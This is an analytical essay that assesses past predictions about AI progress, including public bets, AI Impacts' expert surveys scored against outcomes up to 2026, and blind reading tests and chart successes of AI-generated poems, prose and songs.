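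Alexander predicted that particular errors would disappear, Marcus predicted that there would always be others, and both did fairly well. Their main disagreement was over how far such improvement could go. Alexander put a 66% chance on a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030, for example one that beats a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's. He had tried the questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3.

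Gary Marcus expected GPT-4 to be a great advance, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus*. He published seven predictions about it on Christmas Day 2022, in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. His main point was that trustworthy AI would need a new design with explicit knowledge and models of the world. He later reissued the essay almost word for word with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4", and wrote in *What to expect when you're expecting* that he had been "right on the money" the first time. The reuse could mean that he had identified a lasting weakness, or that the predictions were too loose to fail, since any model that still makes some mistakes would satisfy many of them.

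### Things that text was not supposed to teach

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. His reasoning was that no text in the world explains this, because it is too obvious to write down.

ChatGPT came out ten months later, and users who asked it about the case got the right answer, as they later did from GPT-4. GPT-4 probably didn't learn the answer from the interview, since most of its training text ended in September 2021, before the interview took place. LeCun had said that the machine would never learn the fact, so one counterexample is enough to refute his prediction, even if a correct sentence about a table doesn't show the understanding a child has after pushing one, which he continues to argue language models lack.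 He probably underestimated how much a model could infer from text. Few people write that objects move with the table they are on, but many write about spilled drinks, trays and moving carts, and a model can work out the rule from those.

In June 2022 Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender published in *The Economist* a set of nonsense questions and GPT-3's answers. GPT-3 gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave a date for the second time that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. They took these answers as a sign that GPT-3 did not understand what it was saying.

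Rictic soon replied on the forum LessWrong in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, arguing that GPT-3 imitates whatever speaker the text suggests, and that a quiz presented seriously suggests someone who answers seriously. When the prompt began with an introduction that allowed it to object to silly questions, the same model replied that countries can't be transported and that the bridge couldn't support the weight of one. It still gave a time for walking across the Channel. One commenter doubted part of the explanation, because people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time.

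Hofstadter and Bender were describing GPT-3, not forecasting its successors, so there's no date to score. Their examples are still instructive because GPT-3 already had much of the ability that seemed to be missing. Anyone who judged GPT-3 by those examples would have underestimated it, and would then have been more surprised by later assistants, which OpenAI had trained to object to such questions without a special introduction.

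### Two bets

In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his own midterm exams and graded it a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out two months later and got an A on the same exam. Caplan graded it himself, and with money on the other side he had no reason to be generous. One A couldn't settle the bet, but Caplan had allowed six years for an improvement that took about two months on the first exam.

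According to a comment on Robert_AIZI's *GPT-4* (2023), Barnett had also bet in the other direction, against people who expected very rapid progress towards human-level AI, and he conceded early that March. He said he had changed his mind some months before, partly because of ChatGPT.

Alexander's bet was about AI-generated images, and it is worse for the optimists than its result suggests. In 2022 OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw everything in a description but often combined the parts wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. A reader called Vitor argued that fixing this would take a real model of the world. He and Alexander bet $100 on five such descriptions. Alexander would win if by June 2025 the best image model could get at least three of them right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

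Alexander claimed victory after three months, but professional graders accepted only one of the five images. In January 2024 they accepted two. The llama still had no bell on its tail, and the raven had no key in its mouth. Prediction market users had given a 62% chance that the graders would declare him the winner for 2023. In June 2025 OpenAI's new image generator got all five right on the first try, as he reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Marcus accepted in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won the specific bet, but denied that AI had mastered the general skill. Alexander found that the generator still failed on a longer description, which added a newspaper and a basketball to the fox and the raven.

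Vitor lost the bet, but Alexander's own predictions were much too early. He had originally expected such problems to go away with "a few months of future research", and had then guessed that DALL-E 3 would solve them all in a year or two. DALL-E 3 scored two out of five. By Alexander's own count, another model may have reached three in December 2024, about two and a half years after the bet. He was right that better models of a similar kind would solve the problem, but he needed the bet's generous deadline to win.

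### People who expected the jump

Some people had expected a large improvement. When Marcus and Davis's article appeared in 2020, the education writer Stephen Downes replied that GPT-3's errors were linguistic and that the remedy was ten times more data. The independent writer Gwern was surprised that GPT-3 worked as well as it did, and in *The Scaling Hypothesis* he took this as a reason to expect further gains. Rob Toews of the investment firm Radical Ventures predicted in late 2022 that GPT-4 would be a "dramatic step-change". He was right, though OpenAI had finished training it that August and rumours were circulating.

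The most detailed forecast was Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he posted on LessWrong in August 2021, a few weeks after nostalgebraist drafted his essay. In the story's 2022, large models trained on images as well as text make GPT-3 look primitive. In 2023, the models are larger, excitement is intense, investors pour money into new applications that mostly don't work yet, and critics write bitter articles denying that any of this is real understanding. That describes 2023 well. GPT-4 accepted images, but OpenAI didn't publish its size, so we can't check the prediction about larger models.

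Kokotajlo gave few probabilities, so we can't tell from his story whether he was confident or lucky. He also predicted some advances too late. He had AI playing the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already among the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. Still, he and nostalgebraist were looking at the same models in the same summer, and both had thought hard about them. They disagreed mostly about whether the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would repeat.

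Enthusiasts could be wrong too. Vitor recalled that in June 2020 Alexander had expected models with around 100 trillion parameters by about 2022, nearly 200 times as many as PaLM had. Models improved a great deal while growing far less than he had expected.

### Surprise, and who had been watching

Hofstadter and Bengio expressed their surprise afterwards, in 2023. Hofstadter mentioned translation, intelligible answers to difficult questions, and poetry, and described a kind of terror, like that of an approaching tsunami. A grantmaker who funded AI researchers wrote in Planned Obsolescence of hearing many academics express similar surprise in private.

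For the reasons given earlier, this is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, but Hofstadter had also made a prediction decades before. In 1979 he wrote that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred to write poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could only play chess. Hofstadter had wrongly assumed that these abilities would have to arrive together, which made narrow programs look further away than they were. The programs that later wrote poetry could also hold a conversation, but he still didn't regard them as conscious.

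One objection to making much of anyone's surprise at GPT-4 is that it came nearly three years after GPT-3, with other models released in between. On MMLU, the best score was 68% by June 2022, GPT-3.5 got 70.0%, and a specially trained version of PaLM got 75.2%. About three-quarters of the rise from GPT-3's 43.9% to GPT-4's 86.4% had therefore happened before GPT-4. The public missed most of this progress because it had no chatbot to try until ChatGPT. It then saw GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within four months of each other, so three years of progress seemed to happen in a few months.

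Some people who had followed all this were underwhelmed by GPT-4. The gaps between the first three GPT models had been 248 and 469 days, and one commenter on Robert_AIZI's post had expected GPT-4 in 2021. He thought GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 about as much as GPT-3 had on GPT-2, as Barnett had predicted in December 2022. Because this step had taken about three times as long, he concluded that progress had slowed. Gwern wrote in the same discussion that GPT-4 looked like the obvious next step one might have predicted in May 2020, not like three years' work by researchers he respected. Others replied that the judgment depends on what one measures, and that cutting the error rate from 10% to 5% may matter more to a user than raising accuracy from 50% to 80%.

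The objection explains much of the public's reaction, but not everyone's. The professional forecasters who underestimated progress on MMLU in 2021 knew the latest scores at the time. Some of the academics who spoke to Planned Obsolescence's writer had already used ChatGPT, and GPT-4's programming and reasoning still surprised them. On some tests, the intermediate models' scores were also little help in predicting GPT-4's. Nearly all of the rise in bar exam percentile came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though percentiles exaggerate the jump because so many candidates score near the middle.

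There is a little evidence of how written forecasts changed when GPT-4 was released. Robert_AIZI, the commenter who had expected GPT-4 in 2021, picked six questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus and read the changes off the graphs. Forecasters had moved their dates earlier on four of the six. The check was rough and selective, but these forecasters followed AI closely enough to forecast it for fun. OpenAI knew more than any of them and had used much smaller models to accurately predict GPT-4's text-prediction error, yet it wrote in its own report that some abilities "remain hard to predict".

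## Surveys that asked AI researchers for dates

Most predictions in the last section came from people who already had a view and wanted to publish it. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collects dates from AI researchers who mostly hadn't offered any. She has run her Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016 with nearly the same questions, so we can check the researchers' dates against events and see how the dates changed as AI improved.

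### Who replied

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey drew 738 replies, a 17% response rate, and only about 45 of those people had also answered in 2016. The next survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), expanded to six publication venues, offered each respondent $50, and got 2,778 replies (15%). The newest survey, from late 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

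More than three-quarters of the people invited didn't reply, so those who did might be unusual. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to its questions on AI risk, suggesting that unworried researchers wouldn't have opened the survey. The objection could also apply to the questions about dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

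Grace answers the objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. A larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, with similar recruitment, had a response rate of 4%. Grace did find some differences between those who replied and those who didn't. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and they expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than the others did. Correcting for that would make the overall date earlier, but probably by less than a year.

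*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a separate 2019 survey of the same field had less-cited work than non-respondents and were more likely to be academics. Academics also made up 82% of Grace's 2016 respondents. A high share of academics may have mattered more in 2022, because by then companies were building the largest language models and their staff saw the results months before anyone else.

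### What the survey asks

The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered the same 32 milestones, including games, household chores, school essays and mathematical proofs. The 2023 survey covered 39. To keep the surveys short, each respondent was given only a few milestones, chosen at random. In 2023 each respondent dated four, and each milestone got about 250 estimates. In 2016 some milestones got as few as 24, so a date that people attribute to 352 experts may be based on the answers of only 24.

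The survey asks when a task will be feasible. In 2023 it counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be met before any system has done the task. If a lab demonstrates something in November, it was almost certainly feasible the previous summer. If no lab attempts a task, the milestone could be met without anyone noticing.

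### The grading in 2023

In 2023 Alexander, with the help of three judges, worked out which of the 32 milestones AI had reached and compared the results with the median dates. The 2016 respondents did well. Six milestones had come sooner than their median date and six had come later or were overdue, so the respondents showed no general bias toward early or late dates. Only one outcome fell outside the range they had given. AI had not yet beaten the best human players of Angry Birds, which they had been 90% sure it would do by then.

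This range runs from the date by which respondents gave the milestone a 10% chance to the date by which they gave it a 90% chance. That makes it an 80% interval, although Alexander calls it a 90% interval.

The errors in the two directions balanced out, but they fell on different kinds of task. The tasks that AI managed earlier than forecast were mostly about language and code, such as answering open-ended questions, explaining a computer's moves in a game, and programming simple algorithms like quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. The overdue tasks included StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, telephone banking and folding laundry. The survey opened two months after the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players, which may have made games look easy.

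Alexander's tables are also inconsistent about two tasks, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D model of a scene from a video. He counts both as done when he grades the 2016 survey and as not done when he grades the 2022 survey. If they weren't done, only four milestones had come early by 2023, and the 2016 respondents had expected slightly too much progress.

The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. Nine milestones had already been reached before their median forecast dates, and none had been reached after. Eight of the nine came before the date by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of being reached.

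This result was partly inevitable, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 and Alexander graded the survey in 2023, before any milestone could be late. A fairer test is to count how many of all 32 milestones came before their 10% date. If the respondents were well calibrated, about three would ever do so. Eight did within a year, which is a bad result, though less so than eight out of nine.

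Some of these dates were for things AI had already done. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top human players at Texas hold 'em poker, including a World Series of Poker champion. All three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series. Respondents in 2016 had predicted 2019 for this milestone, but respondents in 2022 predicted 2027. The 2022 respondents also predicted 2025 for writing quicksort code and for sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups, both of which AI had done in 2021.

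Perhaps they assumed that a survey about the future wouldn't ask about the past. A few did answer zero years, but someone unsure of the facts might reasonably have taken the question itself as evidence that the task was still unsolved. Alexander found a way to check this. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones:

- sorting lists much longer than any it had trained on
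- answering simple factual questions better than an expert who can search the web
- doing the same for open-ended factual questions
- giving good answers to questions that have no definite answer
- explaining an AI's moves in a game.

Nobody had done these five tasks when the survey went out, so these were fair questions. The median forecasts put them four to ten years away, about the same as the other tasks. The error was even larger under the survey's definition, which counted a task as feasible if a lab could build a system to do it within a year. A lab that releases a system in November could clearly have met that standard in August, so all five tasks were already feasible.

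The respondents were also poor at predicting which tasks AI would achieve first. The correlation between the predicted and actual order was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the tasks they expected soonest, with a median date of 2020 in the first survey and 2024 in the second. AI had still not achieved it when Alexander wrote.

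Angry Birds may be an unfair example, though. Alexander graded whether AI had beaten the best players, but the survey asked whether a top lab could do it in a year of trying. The large labs had little reason to spend a year on it. The same is true of some other games on the list, so grading by what labs have done will tend to make forecasts look more premature than they were.

### Platt's law

Researchers got worse at this between 2016 and 2022, despite having six more years of evidence. Alexander suggests that they may not have changed much. He cites Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, which holds that every forecast of transformative AI falls about 30 years after the date of the forecast. Thirty years is soon enough to interest the audience, but far enough away that nobody will ask which current research will lead there, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can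 check.

The same could apply to smaller milestones that people expect sooner. Suppose people say "six years" about a problem that sounds hard but possible. They will say 2022 if asked in 2016, and 2028 if asked in 2022. If the milestone is reached in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although both groups gave the same answer.

One way to test this is to look at how far each date moved between the surveys. If respondents had a particular year in mind and had learned nothing new, the dates would have stayed the same. If they had a fixed number of years in mind, each date would have been six years later in the second survey. The median delay was three years, halfway between the two. The mean delay was only about one year, because respondents gave much earlier dates for three milestones: theorem proving by 29 years, a mathematics contest by 24, and a best-selling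 novel by 14.

Alexander's tables contain another sign that respondents were thinking in years from the survey rather than calendar dates. In 2016 the median date for 15 of the 32 milestones was 2026, ten years away. In 2022 it was 2027, five years away, for 16 of them and 2032 for another six. Playing poker, assembling any Lego set, working out the physical laws of a virtual world and folding laundry all got the same date. Half the list is unlikely to become feasible in the same year, so respondents were probably choosing round numbers. The clustering also helps to explain the low correlation, since a list with half its dates tied contains little information about the order.

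The survey's main question asks about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put the date at 2059, which Grace later corrected to 2060. The date had hardly moved in six years, so the time remaining had shrunk from 45 years to about 38. In October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast was 2047, 13 years earlier than it had been about 14 months before.

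Researchers' forecasts for the particular skills they had just watched appear changed far less than their forecasts for human-level AI. On the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the forecasts in 2023 were on average one year earlier than in 2022, though 11 moved later. If researchers had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, all 32 dates would have moved about a year later, so they had learned something from the year's progress.

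### Two dates for nearly the same event

The survey also asks some respondents about the full automation of labour, defined as the point when machines could do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast was 2061 for every task and 2138 for every job, a gap of 77 years. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. The two dates ought to be close, because a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do every job.

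*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap from 2023 as evidence that wording affects the answers, but it misdescribes the easier-sounding milestone. It uses an older definition from a different survey, a machine that can do most human professions about as well as a typical person, which would make a gap quite reasonable. Grace's version requires machines to beat people at everything, which leaves much less room for a real difference.

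Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may think of jobs as involving physical work, or may estimate when employers will adopt the machines even though they are told not to. The question about all jobs also comes after questions about particular ones, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. In 2023 it also came after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

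The last explanation probably accounts for much of it. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will be reluctant to say that machines will soon do every job. AI researchers often seem to think of their own job. In 2016, those who had studied in North America expected machines to replace surgeons in 41 years and AI researchers in 124. When the 2023 respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics.

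The format of the question also changes the dates, even when its meaning stays the same. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get a set of years and give a probability for each. Both methods give points on the same probability curve, but in 2023 the first group put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years and the second group within 34. Grace gives the two groups equal weight, since nobody has shown which method is more accurate. The published date of 2047 therefore combines two estimates that differed by a factor of two.

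Forecasts also varied by region. In 2016, researchers who had studied in Asia gave a combined forecast of 30 years until high-level machine intelligence, while those who had studied in North America gave 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference. If the dates came from knowledge of the technology, one would expect the most accomplished researchers to answer differently from beginners, and where they had studied to matter little.

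This fits Alexander's suspicion that many respondents had never thought about these questions. The first survey took about 12 minutes, which leaves little time to think separately about progress in fields as different as robotics and mathematics. In the 2023 survey, 196 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is inconsistent because anything that has happened by 2033 will also have happened by 2043. Only about one in ten respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

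Grace calls the dates rough estimates, and she and her colleagues write that there are signs their respondents are not accurate forecasters. She defends the estimates by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that an average over many informed people is often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is reasonable, but averaging helps only if the errors cancel out, which they won't if most people make the same mistake.

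Averaging the responses also involves choices, as Adamczewski points out. For the 2016 survey, Alexander's median dates differ from Grace's averaged curves by one year for translation and three for a best-selling novel. For school essays, which Alexander singled out as a perfect prediction, his date is 2023 and Grace's is 2026.

### The same dates at the end of 2026

Alexander graded the surveys when nearly all the hard milestones were still in the future. Since then, the predicted dates for some have arrived and others have been achieved decades early, which changes the comparison between the 2016 and 2022 respondents. The table gives the median dates from his article, with outcomes for the mathematics tasks up to late 2026.

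| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write code for algorithms like quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not done by 2023 |
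| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | mid-2021 | 2027 | not done by 2023 |
| Beat the best humans in a 5K race | 2026 | 2032 | not done by 2023 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | not done by 2023 |

The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems that each require a proof or a justified answer. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the top human score was 90. The date from the 2016 survey was therefore about 26 years too late, and the date from the 2022 survey was about two years too late.

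The theorem milestone requires new results as difficult as those in the best mathematics journals. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so there is little doubt that it has been met. The 2016 respondents were off by 40 years and the 2022 respondents by 11. In 2023 the combined forecast was 22 years, or about 2045. That is later than the 2022 survey's date of 2037, but the two aren't strictly comparable because the 2023 figure comes from one of Grace's averaged curves and not a simple median.

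For the nine milestones that Alexander counted as met in both surveys, the errors in the 2016 dates add up to about 20 years and the errors in the 2022 dates to about 52. Including the Putnam and the theorems adds 66 years to the 2016 total but only 13 to the 2022 total, which puts the 2022 respondents ahead. Adding up years is a crude measure, because a couple of distant dates can dominate the total and milestones not yet met are left out. Even so, the 2022 survey's reputation for especially poor forecasts depends on when one stops counting. Between the two surveys, researchers correctly moved their dates for mathematics much earlier, though not early enough.

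Respondents did worse on a harder question that Grace added in 2023, about solving a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast that year was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports a median of about 2054 in the December 2024 survey. If the two figures are comparable, respondents moved the date back during a year of rapid progress, and their new forecast was 30 years away, which matches Platt's law. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, less than two years after the second survey, though the result still awaits formal validation.

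The 2023 respondents also expected a machine to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, five years before one could prove publishable theorems. Machines proved such theorems after about three years, while electricians still wire new houses. A proof is text, and a computer can check many proofs automatically, so a system can practise on enormous numbers of them. A robot that practises wiring has to drill into real walls or rely on a simulation of them. The respondents' ordering reflects most people's impression that wiring a house is easier than advancing mathematics.

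The status of the three physical tasks in the table is harder to update than that of the mathematics. Robots could do none of them when Alexander graded the forecasts. Robots have since folded clothes and run road races in public, but laundry and Lego are probably still undone, because a robot would have to fold laundry as well as the best humans and be able to build any Lego model, not just one. By 2023, laundry was at least a year and a half past the date forecast in the 2016 survey, making it one of the clearest cases in which the researchers expected too much. The 2022 respondents forecast it for 2027.

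## Creative writing: predicted dates and blind reading tests

Four of the milestones in Grace's surveys concern essays, songs and fiction. One is to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Another is to produce a song, as a complete audio file, that is good enough to reach the US Top 40. The other two are to produce a new song that experienced listeners can't tell from one by an artist such as Taylor Swift, and to write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times best-seller list.

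| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | among the soonest of 39 tasks |
| Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | before 2030 |
| Song that passes for Taylor Swift's | 2026 | 2027 | by 2028 |
| New York Times best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | about 2030 |

The dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys are the medians in Alexander's tables. Those from the 2023 survey come from Grace's averaged curves, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Grace and colleagues reported at least an even chance of the Swift-like song by 2028, AI Impacts put the best-seller at about 2030, and Gizmodo reported that researchers expected the Top 40 song before 2030.

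Only the best-seller date moved earlier between 2016 and 2022. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, had already put that date at 2034, possibly because language models had improved. The paper gives the 2016 date as 2059, 13 years later than Alexander's median. Only 27 people answered the question in 2016.

The 2022 dates for songs are also odd, because respondents expected a Top 40 song two years later than one that experienced listeners would take for a new Taylor Swift song. A song that could pass as hers would presumably be good enough for the Top 40. Perhaps respondents thought that her songs reach the charts partly because they are hers.

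### The essay

The 2016 respondents gave AI a 10% chance of writing the essay by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2031. Alexander judged that AI reached the milestone in 2023, their median date.

Levermore (2023) graded the same 32 milestones in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, and still counted the essay as not yet achieved. He gave the 2016 median forecasts an overall Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. His method rounded the essay forecast down to 10%, which scored 0.01 because he counted the essay as not achieved. Counting it as achieved would have changed that score to 0.81 and raised the overall score to about 0.235, removing more than half of the advantage over answering 50% every time.

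Under the survey's definition, an essay that AI first wrote in 2023 was already feasible in 2022, so the 2016 median was about a year late and the 2022 median about three years late. When the 2022 survey closed on 3 August, respondents were predicting a three-year wait for a capability that OpenAI had nearly finished building. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that month.

The condition about plagiarism detectors has become ambiguous since 2016. Detectors then looked for copied text, and a language model easily passes that check because it mostly writes new sentences. Schools now also use software that looks for signs of AI writing and often catches ordinary chatbot prose. If that software counts as a plagiarism detector, a model must both write well and avoid being identified as AI to meet the milestone.

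### Blind reading tests

A school essay can get a high grade without having much literary quality. Researchers have tested quality more directly by giving people human and AI texts without saying which is which.

The best-known test is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), in which Porter and Machery showed non-expert readers poems by well-known poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers correctly judged whether a poem was by a person or a machine 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, other readers rated the AI poems higher overall, but people gave a poem lower ratings when they were told it was by AI. Porter and Machery suspected that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence by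 the AI.

Other studies have found the opposite, and *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes much of the conflict to who is judging. Ordinary readers often prefer AI text, while literary experts consistently favour human writers. The paper models each reader's judgment as a weighted sum of a text's features, so a reader who cares most about easy reading and one who cares most about originality can rank the same two stories in opposite orders without either being wrong.

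In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) gave the same texts to 28 readers with creative-writing degrees and 516 college-educated general readers. Graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes, as well as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage, once for quality and once for closeness to the author's style. They made 10,920 judgements in all.

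When the models had only instructions and a few examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages for both quality and style. General readers somewhat preferred the AI's writing for quality and saw no difference in style. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. After that, trained readers chose the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style. General readers chose it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style.

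The odds ratios in the paper's summary, such as 8.16 for the trained readers on style, make the differences look larger than these percentages do. At a 74% win rate, the odds of an AI win are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.85, and the odds of a human win are the inverse, so the ratio between them is 2.85 squared, or about 8.1. For the trained readers' judgements of quality before fine-tuning, the ratio was 0.13, which implies by the same conversion that they chose the AI passage about 26% of the time. They therefore preferred the human writers by nearly three to one, not by the eightfold margin that the paper describes.

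General readers also hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on quality before fine-tuning and 0.12 after it. Trained readers scored 0.41 before and 0.67 after. The general readers' preference for AI is therefore an overall tendency among people with very mixed tastes, while the trained readers seem to have used something closer to a shared standard.

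The study is good evidence about short imitations but weaker evidence about literature. The human writers had to imitate someone else, and the AI never competed against a passage by the real author. At 450 words, the passages were also too short to need a sustained plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought language models couldn't yet keep a story coherent over thousands of words, but expected that to change. Developers have released much stronger models since.

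### Songs on the charts

AI-made songs had several commercial successes in 2026. In June, Wexler's *The ‘Puerto Rico Song’ Is the Song of the Summer* (2026) described an AI-made track that had spread widely online. That summer "Rubberz", a synth-pop song by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, entered the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. Qué!'s *Un rapero de Shoreline Mafia llega al Billboard* (2026) reported that he denied making it with AI, but said the evidence suggested he had. Two days later, Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reported apparent confirmation, which would make it the first AI-generated song on that chart. In November, an AI-generated ballad topped South Korea's Melon chart for three days in a row, according to The Korea Daily's *'0 Copyright Fee' AI Track Claims #1 on Melon Chart* (2026).

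None of these strictly shows that the Top 40 milestone was met. A song can enter the Hot 100 without reaching the top 40, and Melon's chart is Korean. But the survey only required a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, and a song that can lead a large national chart for three days probably is. If so, the 2016 median of 2026 was about right and the 2022 median of 2029 was too late.

Grace's two question formats also gave different forecasts for a Top 40 song in 2016. Levermore points out that respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% said ten years, while those asked for the probability within ten years said 27.5%. The first answer gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the milestone counts as met in 2026. The second gets 0.53 if it does and 0.08 if it doesn't. For the Swift-like song, though, asking for a probability produced the earlier forecast.

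A few hits are also weak evidence about the typical AI song. Tate (2026), in *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*, reported that people upload tens of thousands of AI songs to streaming services every day. Even 20,000 a day would be more than seven million a year. With that many attempts, a system could reach the Top 40 even if nearly everything it produced was forgettable, because listeners would have picked out the exception.

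Settling the Taylor Swift milestone would take a blind test rather than charts. People who know her music well would have to compare AI songs with her unreleased ones, because they would recognise anything already released. The fine-tuned prose is the nearest parallel, but a loose one, because it beat other imitators and not the authors they were imitating.

### Rules, disclosure and sales

The music industry is also changing what a chart position measures. Tate reported in July 2026 that the major record labels wanted charts around the world to exclude AI songs. The journalist Joshua Barnett reported in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* (2026) that by late August Australia's recording industry association, ARIA, had decided to remove AI-generated tracks from its charts, while streaming services still carried them. An AI song in Australia can now draw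 as many listeners as a human hit without charting, so a forecast that AI songs would chart there would fail because of the rule change, regardless of the music's quality.

Such rules also give musicians a reason to hide their use of AI, and the dispute over "Rubberz" suggests how hard it can be to establish the facts. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) points out that the new rules cover AI-generated recordings but not AI-assisted songwriting, so a person could sing a song that a machine wrote and stay on the chart. Grace's milestone excludes that case because it requires the system to produce the finished audio.

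The best-seller milestone has similar problems. Grace asked for a novel or short story "good enough" to make the list, but Alexander's table shortens this to a novel that "becomes" a best-seller, which is a stricter test. Sales depend on marketing and the author's reputation as well as the writing, so a lack of AI best-sellers wouldn't show that AI can't write something good enough for the list.

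AI may also have helped to write successful books without readers knowing. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that AI-generated books have become popular among self-published titles on Amazon's Kindle store, and that a fantasy author published a novel that still contained a prompt asking an AI to emulate another writer's style. Software won't reliably detect such books. Pangram, the detector in their study, identified 97% of the passages that the models wrote from instructions alone, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. Anyone counting AI best-sellers would therefore have to rely largely on authors to disclose their use of AI.

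Disclosing that a book is AI-written may reduce its sales, if buyers react to the label as Porter and Machery's readers did. The "Puerto Rico Song" and the Korean ballad are evidence that the label doesn't always prevent success, since the press described both as AI-made, though it is unclear how many listeners knew or cared. People may also be more forgiving about a free three-minute song than about a novel they have to buy and spend a week reading.

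### Fluency before hits

The 2022 respondents were still predicting fluent AI prose when it had nearly arrived. Levermore and Alexander could disagree about whether AI had managed a school essay because no public event marked that milestone, whereas a chart entry has a date that anyone can look up. Teachers began receiving competent AI essays without anyone announcing that a forecast had come true.

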